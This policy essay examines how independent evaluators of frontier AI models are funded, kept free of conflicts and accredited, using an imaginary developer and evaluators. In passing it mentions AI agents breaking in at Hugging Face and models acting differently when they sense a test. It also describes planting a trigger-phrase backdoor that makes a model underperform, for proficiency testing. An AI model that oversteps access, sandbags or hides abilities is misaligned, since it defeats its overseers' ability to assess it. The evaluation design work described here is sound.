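| Donors | The evaluator, with the developer's consent | Donors may own AI shares, and developers may refuse access |
| A levy on developers | A fund administrator | It needs a new law and a new institution |

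The easiest arrangement is for the developer to pay the evaluator. When Anthropic hired Accenture in September, it acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it would prefer pooled or government money. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

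Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic's fees, so it would probably pass a test of financial independence. But it also helps clients adopt AI, and a damning report on Claude would hurt that business, so it still has a financial interest in the result. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, says in its letter on embedding that evaluators shouldn't have "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. Accenture's relationship with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with that condition. American law similarly bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues propose barring AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the developers they test.

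A developer can also pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a bank by an independent "skilled person" and make the bank pay for it. Sometimes the bank appoints the reviewer, but the regulator can also do so itself. An AI regulator with this power could start with a single model that raised concerns and wouldn't need a permanent fund to pay evaluators.

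Government funding frees evaluators from financial dependence on developers but exposes them to the government's own interests. A ministry that wants a national AI champion, or fears losing access to the next model, may not welcome an alarming report. Government funding also makes taxpayers pay to check products that earn private companies billions.

Donors can act faster than governments and pay for research that no customer would buy. But their money may come from the industry under test. The Next Web reports that the head of Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. His foundation funds Redwood Research, one of the groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. If more evaluators rely on such money, a fall in AI share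 prices could cut funding for outside scrutiny just as it pushes developers to spend less on safety.

### How a common fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay a compulsory levy into a common fund and have no say over who tests them. They reason that developers create the risks, profit from the products and know the most about them, so users and taxpayers shouldn't bear the cost. An administrator would collect the money and assign the work to evaluators. It would sit within the body that approves evaluators but have its own governance, and neither developers nor evaluators would help run it.

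Suppose the fund has to cover 80 evaluations a year, a plausible figure for the EU's Code, at $300,000 each. That comes to $24 million. The proposal also sets money aside for repeat tests and investigations, shared methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and administration. If these cost half as much again, the fund needs $36 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue that paid a tenth of this would owe $3.6 million, or 0.018 percent of its revenue. (The fees in the proposal depend on workload as well as on a sliding scale, so a company that released many complex models would pay more.)

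When Castell has a new model ready, the process would run roughly as follows.

1. The administrator invites bids, and each interested laboratory submits a plan for the evaluation.
2. A committee with fixed terms and conflict rules discards the plans that are technically inadequate, then compares the others on cost and other grounds. If several laboratories qualify, it can rotate the work among them.
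3. Castell may object that a laboratory has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but it can't propose a friendlier one.
4. The laboratory is paid at agreed stages, such as when it has collected its data and when it submits its final assessment. It earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.
5. Castell and the oversight body receive the findings. The administrator doesn't, so it can't reward laboratories for their conclusions.

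This design removes the first premise of the bias argument and much of the third. It also weakens the fourth, because it has a reserve for repeat tests that neither the funders nor the original evaluator can veto. The design is therefore close to the Gujarat package, but it replaces most of the randomness with competitive bids.

American precedents for a levy-funded system in which an administrator assigns evaluators are incomplete. Public companies pay fees to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors, but they still hire and pay their own auditors. Drug companies pay fees that support the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, but they run their own clinical trials. These examples show that a levy can raise the money, but not whether an administrator can assign hundreds of evaluations fairly and on time.

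Timing is the main practical problem. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between leading developers' model releases at about two months. If bidding takes four weeks and testing another four, a developer would have to notify the fund almost as soon as it had released its previous model. The administrator could avoid this by appointing evaluators for a year at a time. Evaluators would also start trying to please the administrator, since it would be their most important customer, but unlike a developer it would have no model to sell.

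Other proposals also rely on an intermediary. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would make one institution responsible for accreditation, funding and independence. A plan in Tech Policy Press is modeled on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which grew out of steam boiler testing. Until a legislature creates such a fund, developers could set up a trust like Meta's. Meta's trust started with $130 million, or about $22 million a year, which is close to the cost of the 80 evaluations. However, developers could let the trust's money run out.

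### AEF-1

Evaluators have written their own rules through the AI Evaluator Forum, which published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations, in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters, so some of the organisations the standard is meant to hold to account also helped to shape or promote it. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop where the AI Office discussed the same subject with experts.

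AEF-1 requires that the company under test have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman criticised these terms on 3 December 2026. He finds that AEF-1's roughly 19 pages do not engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields (Bak-Coleman 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*).

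Bak-Coleman's best example is the checklist question about whether staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no, as can one who is negotiating a job there. He found cases of both. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic's research in November was discussing a job with Anthropic. Another METR researcher had left OpenAI before working on a report that covered the company, and the report's checklist didn't mention this. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

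METR has a partial answer, because Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own published disclosures. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts also arguably covers both cases. But a checklist should prompt people to disclose what they forget or would rather not mention, and this one had no question about either case. A question about the past four years would take almost no effort and wouldn't exclude anyone, since PNAS requires disclosure, not abstention.

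Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 would bar only the company under test from controlling the evaluator. A rival developer could control it as long as its shares in the evaluator were disclosed. His example is Goodfire, which Anthropic invested in during 2025 and OpenAI chose as an embedded assessor in November 2026. The public record doesn't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, or even that it still holds the shares. A small stake with no board seat probably shouldn't disqualify Goodfire, but readers of its findings on OpenAI should know about it. Control by a rival should disqualify an evaluator, because the rival gains from a bad result.

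### The revolving door

Bak-Coleman's wider complaint in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) is that people and money circulate among AI companies, the charities of wealthy investors, and the Forum's twelve member organisations. For example, the head of one member, Guidelight, has worked as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and as an AI programme director at a charitable foundation. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if investors in oil companies funded charities that funded the companies' inspectors.

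His test, borrowed from METR's conflict policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less. Many people probably would. His maps of connections don't show that any particular result was wrong, though, and he says his concern is the structure and how it looks, not individuals' intentions.

Evaluators who used to work at Castell and those who hope to work there should face different rules. Former employees may keep old loyalties or shares, but they also know where Castell's testing is weak. Selling the shares and disclosing the job deals with much of the problem. Evaluators who hope to join Castell are a greater worry, because what they write now could affect the offer. They should stop working on Castell's evaluation when talks begin. A ban on joining Castell for a year after signing a report on it would be stronger, but it would make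 evaluators' jobs less attractive in a field that already struggles to recruit.

### Working for both the regulator and the developer

Suppose a laboratory earns 10 percent of its income from Castell and 30 percent from the AI Office. FAR.AI, METR, SecureBio and Transluce all work for the AI Office and have also tested developers' models or supplied tests for them, though not always for a fee. A rule against working with both developers and the AI Office would leave the AI Office with few experienced evaluators.

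The laboratory should be allowed to work for both Castell and the AI Office, but not on the same model. If it told Castell in March that its model Heron was safe, and the AI Office asked it to check Heron in November, it would be reviewing its own work. An alarming result would embarrass the laboratory as well as Castell. The restriction should also cover Heron's close successors, because they will share its weaknesses and will probably be tested with the same methods.

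The laboratory should also keep the AI Office's secret tests out of its commercial work, since Castell could train its next model to pass them. If Castell provided 60 percent of the laboratory's income instead of 10, the AI Office should treat the laboratory as Castell's contractor and use another evaluator, even for work on other developers, because they are Castell's rivals.

### A donor who owns AI shares

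Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets donors' stakes in AI companies go undisclosed. Suppose a donor owns $2 billion of Castell's shares and gives a laboratory $5 million a year, half its budget. If the laboratory published a report that lowered Castell's value by 5 percent, the donor would lose $100 million, twenty times the yearly grant. The laboratory's managers could notice this without the donor saying anything.

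Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. That removes the donor's personal gain, but if the charity's grants come from those shares, the laboratory's future budget still rises and falls with Castell's value. A more persuasive reply is that donors to AI safety often want to hear about dangers, so the pressure may be to raise alarm. That would offset the bias only by luck, and it gives readers another reason to want to know who the donors are.

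This laboratory isn't financially independent of Castell and shouldn't be its only outside evaluator. It could become independent enough if the donor committed the money irrevocably for several years, had no say over projects or staff, and supplied a much smaller share of the budget, say under a fifth. Either way, the laboratory should publish the donor's stake. It could more freely evaluate a developer in which the donor has no stake, unless that developer competes with Castell.

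### Hoping to be invited back

An evaluator who has no fee, shares or job offer from a developer may still want access to its next model. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this conflict of interest, and he is right that disclosure does little, since almost every evaluator of unreleased models would have to disclose the same conflict.

An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften bad findings, so its clean reports are less believable than its alarming ones. In the earlier example of a test that detects a danger nine times in ten, a clean report lowered the chance that Heron was dangerous from 20 percent to about 2 percent. If the laboratory reports half of its alarming findings as clean, a clean report lowers the chance to only about 12 percent. An alarming report remains fully credible, because the laboratory had an incentive not to write it. METR has published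 several criticisms of Anthropic while relying on it for access, which suggests that evaluators don't always give in to this pressure.

Such an evaluator should therefore count as external. Its warnings deserve full weight, but its reassurances need support from published evidence or a second team. Castell could do more by promising access for several years and letting neutral trustees decide whether it has good cause to end the arrangement, as Meta's trustees do for Oversight Board members. In the EU, evaluators appointed by the Commission don't need an invitation, because the developer must give them access to the model or risk a fine.

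## How evaluators are qualified, licensed and accredited

An evaluator can be independent of a developer and still be bad at the job. At present, the developer usually decides who is competent to test its frontier model. There is no formal accreditation for evaluators of frontier models. In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues wrote that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators existed. Governments have started to build other kinds of approval, which differ in who grants them and in how much they show about an evaluator's competence.

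| Form of approval | Who decides | Example | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's judgement | The developer | EU Code of Practice | In use |
| Regulator's score | The supervisor of developers | AI Office proposal | Under discussion |
| Public register | Nobody judges competence at entry | California AB 1405 | Opens by January 2029 |
| Designation or licence | A government agency | California SB 813, Ohio HB 628 | California's criteria due by January 2028; Ohio's bill pending |
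| Accreditation | A specialist body that others oversee | ISO/IEC 17025 | Routine in other industries, absent here |

Two imaginary evaluators, Alder and Marchmont, show how much the choice matters. Both have applied to evaluate the biological risks of Heron, a model from the imaginary developer Castell. Alder is a group of six virologists and engineers whose best work is a set of biological tests that it built for a government and may not show to anyone else. Marchmont is an audit firm with 3,000 staff and several accreditations for other work, but nobody there has handled a pathogen or tested a frontier model.

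### What a developer must check under the Code

The Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code lists three requirements for an outside evaluator. The evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk and be skilled and experienced in testing models, it must have appropriate information security, and it must have agreed to protect any of the developer's confidential information it needs to access.

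The Code gives examples of what counts as expertise in the people who do the work:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field.

Qualifications such as a relevant PhD or three years' experience are only "indicative", and the team as a whole has to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A professor of virology who has never tested a model has a relevant PhD but couldn't do the evaluation alone. In a new field, study or work in a closely related one can replace the three years. Few people have spent three years testing whether an agent can escape a sandbox, for example, but someone who has spent ten years breaking into corporate networks might qualify to do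 it.

Alder should pass. Castell can read the CVs of Alder's staff, inspect the group's security and ask the government for a reference without seeing the secret tests. Marchmont has excellent security and will sign any reasonable confidentiality agreement, but it lacks the required expertise. It could fix this by hiring virologists or by bringing in Alder as a subcontractor, because the Code's examples apply to the team that runs the evaluation, not to the firm as a whole.

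Castell's engineers probably understand model testing better than most officials do, so Castell is well placed to judge whether an evaluator is competent. But it also has a reason to choose badly, because Marchmont is better known and less likely to find problems. The AI Office normally learns the reasons for Castell's choice through the Model Report, around the time of release. If the Office then disagreed with the choice, the public would already be using a model that no competent outsider had tested.

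The Code requires independence separately from these three requirements. Evaluators can vouch for their own independence under AEF-1, though Bak-Coleman finds serious loopholes in its rules.

### The AI Office's proposed score

Castell could learn in advance what the AI Office thinks of an evaluator if the Office adopted a scoring system. The Office presented a proposal for one to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the discussion on 21 October. The system would score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission, evaluators should have expertise in the risk, have the skills to assess it, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

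The experts mostly welcomed the proposal but raised concerns and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The independence criteria were always likely to be contentious, because the European Commission had selected participants partly for their experience in evaluating models with systemic risk, and organisations with that experience often rely on developers for fees or access. These organisations know the practical difficulties best, but many of them could also be scored under the proposal.

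Much depends on whether a high mark for one quality can make up for a low mark for the other. For the reader of a report, the two qualities multiply:

chance that readers learn of a real danger = chance the team finds it × chance the team reports what it finds

Suppose Alder would find a danger in Heron nine times in ten but would report only half of what it found, because Castell provides most of Alder's income. Readers would learn of the danger 45 percent of the time. Marchmont would report everything but find the danger only one time in ten, so readers would learn of it 10 percent of the time. Averaging the finding and reporting rates gives Alder 70 percent and Marchmont 55 percent, which overstates both and hides most of the gap between them. Requiring a minimum score for each quality would work better than combining the scores.

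However, a strict minimum standard for evaluators can reduce the number of external evaluations, because the Code lets a developer go ahead without an external evaluator if it can't appoint a qualified one. If three teams can test for biological risk and the standard excludes two, more developers will be able to claim that exemption. Since a flawed evaluation is often better than none, the Office could instead expect a developer to use the best evaluator available and explain that evaluator's weaknesses in the Model Report.

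The proposal has little legal weight so far. The October report sets out the Office's current views, which may change as the field develops, and a workshop report can't add duties to the AI Act or the Code. But signatories of the Code recognise that they must interpret its safety chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. If the Office turned its scoring system into guidance, Castell would struggle to defend a low-scoring evaluator as "adequately qualified". The workshop did not cover the experts the Commission appoints under Article 92.

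A score would also help with Alder's secrecy, because the Office could examine the confidential tests without passing them to Castell. If the British government owned the tests, though, Alder would need its permission first.

Organisations joined the AI Office's existing Network of Evaluators by giving their consent at one of two workshops, in December 2024 and April 2025, so membership doesn't mean that the Office has approved them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that members reviewed third-party evaluations at a workshop in spring 2025 to inform later EU rules on testing. This probably improved the rules, but it wasn't an approval of the organisations that produced the evaluations. The think tank interface urged the Office to run "a clear accreditation scheme" for the network, which it thought would also make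 developers more willing to share information with evaluators.

### California's public register

A register shows who offers a service and gives the public somewhere to complain. California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, will create one for AI auditors. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2029 to open it, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

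Registration requires paperwork but no examination. An auditor supplies its contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and a list of the state laws under which it conducts audits. It must also file a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. An auditor that makes no such claim apparently does not have to provide this explanation. The agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

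The rules on conduct are stricter. An auditor may not audit its own work, and must turn down an audit if a financial, business or employment interest could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. The auditor must list in its report what it did not assess and any important gaps in its access, and must keep its evidence for ten years. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

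Lawmakers weakened the rule on auditors going to work for their clients before passing the bill. An earlier version banned such moves for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with a client, but only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to join Castell could therefore open talks the day after finishing the report.

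It is less clear whether the register will cover model evaluations at all. A covered audit assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. A laboratory's virology test of Heron measures the model, so it probably falls outside this definition. An audit of whether Castell followed the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires falls inside it, even if Castell ordered the audit voluntarily. (The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an early version of the bill as setting standards for auditing "pursuant to any state statutes", which sounds narrower.) A laboratory's attempt to break Heron's safeguards is harder to classify, because if Castell promised those safeguards in its framework, they may be systems it needs to comply.

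Alder might find registration expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analyzed an earlier version of the bill, estimated the agency's costs at $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover $5 million and 50 auditors split it equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but doesn't require them to cover all of it, so the actual fee could be much lower. Secrecy is also a problem for Alder. An auditor may redact its operating procedure only to protect trade secrets, and a government's biological tests may not count as Alder's trade secrets. Alder could probably describe its approach in general terms without revealing the tests.

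Marchmont would have an easier time, especially if it has a California accountancy permit. The law treats licensed accounting firms as meeting its rules on independence, competence and the content of reports, provided they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards require competence, so Marchmont still shouldn't sign a biology report it doesn't understand. But if the agency found a violation, the investigation would pass to the California Board of Accountancy, which is better equipped to judge conflicts of interest than the quality of a virology test.

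### Designation in California and licensing in Ohio

When a state designates evaluators, officials decide whether they are competent. California's SB 813, signed on the same day as AB 1405, will let the Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). The California Senate calls the framework voluntary and says it starts on 1 January 2027. Kalkar and colleagues write that would-be IVOs must be designated by 2028, but the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) only requires the agency to finish its application rules and criteria by 1 January 2028, so the first designations could come later.

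Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system or model, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result. Grounds for suspension or termination will include conflicts of interest, false statements and cybersecurity lapses.

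The working groups that advise on the criteria must include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers can explain what is technically possible, but their employers have an interest in who may test their models. The officials in charge have little relevant experience. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning about the job and its pitfalls.

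No developer has to hire an IVO, so demand will depend partly on the scheme's value in court. If Castell faces a lawsuit over harm from Heron, an audit done under an identified standard will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Its value as evidence should depend on the standard. Under a version of the bill that the California State Assembly analysed in July 2026, a new commission would have written a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". The final law omits the commission and both standards, and leaves the agency to identify standards with help from the working groups. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. That could happen here if a state-approved auditor with weak methods impresses juries.

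Alder could fare better as an IVO than on the register, since SB 813 allows redactions in an IVO's annual reports for national security and public safety as well as trade secrets. The agency would still have to judge tests that it might not be allowed to read. Marchmont could meet the requirement for technical experts by "otherwise engaging" them, for instance as consultants, and the criteria would need to ensure that those consultants do the work. The law also doesn't divide designations by type of risk, so Marchmont might earn one for checking recruitment software and then use it to sell a biological evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues would prevent this by designating evaluators only for defined categories of work, and by letting several organisations apply together as long as one is accountable. The agency could write both ideas into its criteria.

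Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would create a voluntary licence for evaluators, issued by the state's attorney general. According to Kalkar and colleagues, applicants would need to be independent of the AI industry and have methods rigorous enough for the risks they choose to assess. The state could revoke a licence if an evaluator's independence were compromised or its methods became obsolete.

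The provision on obsolete methods suits frontier testing because a question set that was difficult a year ago may now reveal nothing. Independence from the whole industry is much harder to achieve than independence from the company under test. Read strictly, this condition could exclude almost every experienced evaluator of frontier models, including Alder if it has ever taken a fee from a developer. Marchmont might pass because it has never worked in the field. Illinois, by comparison, requires auditors to be competent but doesn't require state approval.

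### How accreditation works in other industries

Factories, hospitals and water companies rely on accredited laboratories. The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for testing and calibration laboratories, and ISO/IEC 17020 does the same for inspection bodies. ISO/IEC 17011 covers the accreditation bodies that assess both. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another under international agreements.

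A water laboratory would go through roughly these steps:

1. It applies for a defined scope, such as measuring lead in drinking water by a named method.
2. Assessors, including a specialist in that method, read its procedures and watch its staff at work.
3. They check that the method suits its purpose, that the laboratory knows how uncertain its results are, and that it gets the right answer on samples whose lead content is already known.
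4. The laboratory corrects any failings, and people who took no part in the assessment decide whether to accredit it.
5. The accreditation body returns at least every two years and reassesses the laboratory within five.

Accreditation relies on a test method staying useful for years. UK AISI's cyber estimates of February 2026 used a token limit that was far too low for the attacks that beat its Zero Energy network later that year. A laboratory accredited in February to run a test with that limit would have held a valid certificate even though the test might miss such an attack. An accreditation body can reduce the problem by granting a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory update its methods within agreed bounds. But the body would need to know which updates are sound, and AISI's account of the July meeting in Seoul lists open questions in AI measurement alongside the international network's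 best practice.

There are also no known samples for checking an evaluator's results. A chemist can add a measured amount of lead to clean water, but nobody can give a frontier model a measured amount of bioweapons ability. Many models also behave differently when they detect signs of a test. The accreditation body would need specialist assessors too, and it would have to find them among the few dozen people who already do this work, so Alder's assessor might come from a rival laboratory that competes for the same contracts.

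Other parts of the system would carry over with little change. An accreditation body could check an evaluator's security, records and handling of complaints, and whether it states uncertainty in its reports. ISO/IEC 17020, the inspection standard, leaves more room for professional judgement than ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory testing standard, so it may better suit an expert attempt to break Heron's safeguards. Kalkar and colleagues recommend starting with expertise and quality management, which assessors can verify now, and adding validated methods once they exist. They would let a small evaluator meet the quality requirements with detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of a compliance department.

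That concession matters because accreditation based on good management favours Marchmont, which has departments to handle the paperwork. Alder's six people would lose weeks of testing time to it. Customers might also take Marchmont's certificate as proof that the firm can find dangerous biological abilities, when the certificate shows only that the firm is well run.

The AI industry already has accredited certification for AI management systems, meaning a company's policies and procedures for handling AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify these systems. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an accredited firm, Schellman, had certified its management system. Dubai launched its AI Seal the same month to help government bodies identify trusted AI suppliers. A buyer can learn something about an AI company from the certificate or the seal, but neither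 shows that an outside team can find a dangerous ability in a model.

### Proficiency tests

In a proficiency test, an organiser sends laboratories a sample whose contents it knows and checks their results against those contents. Kalkar and colleagues propose such tests for AI evaluators, run by organisations that meet the relevant international standard, ISO/IEC 17043. Forensic laboratories use similar tests. Some of the AI evaluators' tests could be hidden among ordinary jobs, so that evaluators can't make a special effort on them.

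The organiser first needs a model with a hidden behaviour that the organiser already knows about. It can, for example, train one to do badly on chemistry questions unless the prompt contains a certain phrase. The organiser can measure the model's true ability by using the phrase, and the evaluator has to uncover that ability without knowing the phrase exists. In a related exercise in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams of researchers to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its internals or training data, failed. An organiser should therefore give every evaluator the same access, or the test will measure access as well as skill.

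A test with only a few models is enough to expose a very weak evaluator. Suppose the organiser uses five models with hidden abilities and sets the pass mark at four. An evaluator that finds such abilities nine times in ten has a 92 percent chance of passing, while one that finds them three times in ten has a 3 percent chance. A mediocre evaluator that finds them seven times in ten is harder to catch, because it would still pass 53 percent of the time. With 20 models and a pass mark of 17, the mediocre evaluator's chance falls to 11 percent and the good one's is 87 percent. However, 20 models at 20 working days each would occupy a team for almost two years, so the organiser would need much shorter tasks. It should also include models without hidden abilities, or an evaluator could pass by reporting one every time.

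Proficiency tests are the only form of approval that directly estimates an evaluator's detection rate, which readers need to interpret a clean report. They are also the fairest to Alder, which can prove its skill without revealing its confidential work, and the hardest on Marchmont. The main doubt is whether success at finding planted abilities predicts success at finding natural ones. Training a model for the test may leave traces that skilled evaluators learn to spot, and a frontier model's real abilities may be spread across long tasks that no short test covers.

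Kalkar and colleagues also suggest a personal credential for evaluators, similar to a privacy professional's certificate, which must be renewed every two years. An evaluator's designation would then depend on its staff holding the credential. Two years is a long time in a field where test sets can become too easy within months. The exam also might not test practical skill, so Marchmont could send 50 accountants on the course and have them all pass even if none could get a dangerous answer out of Heron.

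### An auditor of auditors

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers the firms that audit public companies' financial statements, then examines a selection of their finished audits. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board.

Kalkar and colleagues want a similar body to designate AI evaluators and review their work, without conducting evaluations of its own. It would examine some evaluations chosen at random, some with especially serious consequences, and any that attracted credible complaints. It would then accept the evaluation, accept it with corrections, or find it materially deficient. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures,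 an evaluator would be barred from taking new work and could lose its designation. The body need not be part of government, since a non-profit, ABET, already accredits American engineering degrees.

This approach handles changing methods better than accreditation does, because an inspector can ask whether a conclusion was justified by what evaluators knew at the time, even if the method is now obsolete. Reviewing finished work would also reveal that Marchmont's team asked Heron each question once and stopped after three days, even if its files were in perfect order. But Heron could already be on the market by then. Alder's files would be harder to review, because the inspectors would need clearance from the government that owns its tests. If they couldn't get it, that government could review the secret part and share only its verdict.

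The workload is manageable. If the EU's Code led to 80 evaluations a year, the body could review a fifth of them, or 16. With three inspectors spending ten working days on each, that comes to 480 person-days, or little more than two full-time staff. Paying the inspectors would be easier than finding people who understand the subject but don't work for an evaluator or a developer.

The oversight body would also need the power to act on its findings. Schwab and colleagues report that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks that power. Even with it, an oversight body might hesitate to suspend one of the only two teams that can test for biological risk, because the other team couldn't take on all the work and some developers would then have a good excuse to use neither. Until there are more teams, it would do better to make a weak evaluator repeat its tests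 under supervision and suspend evaluators only for dishonesty or serious security failures.
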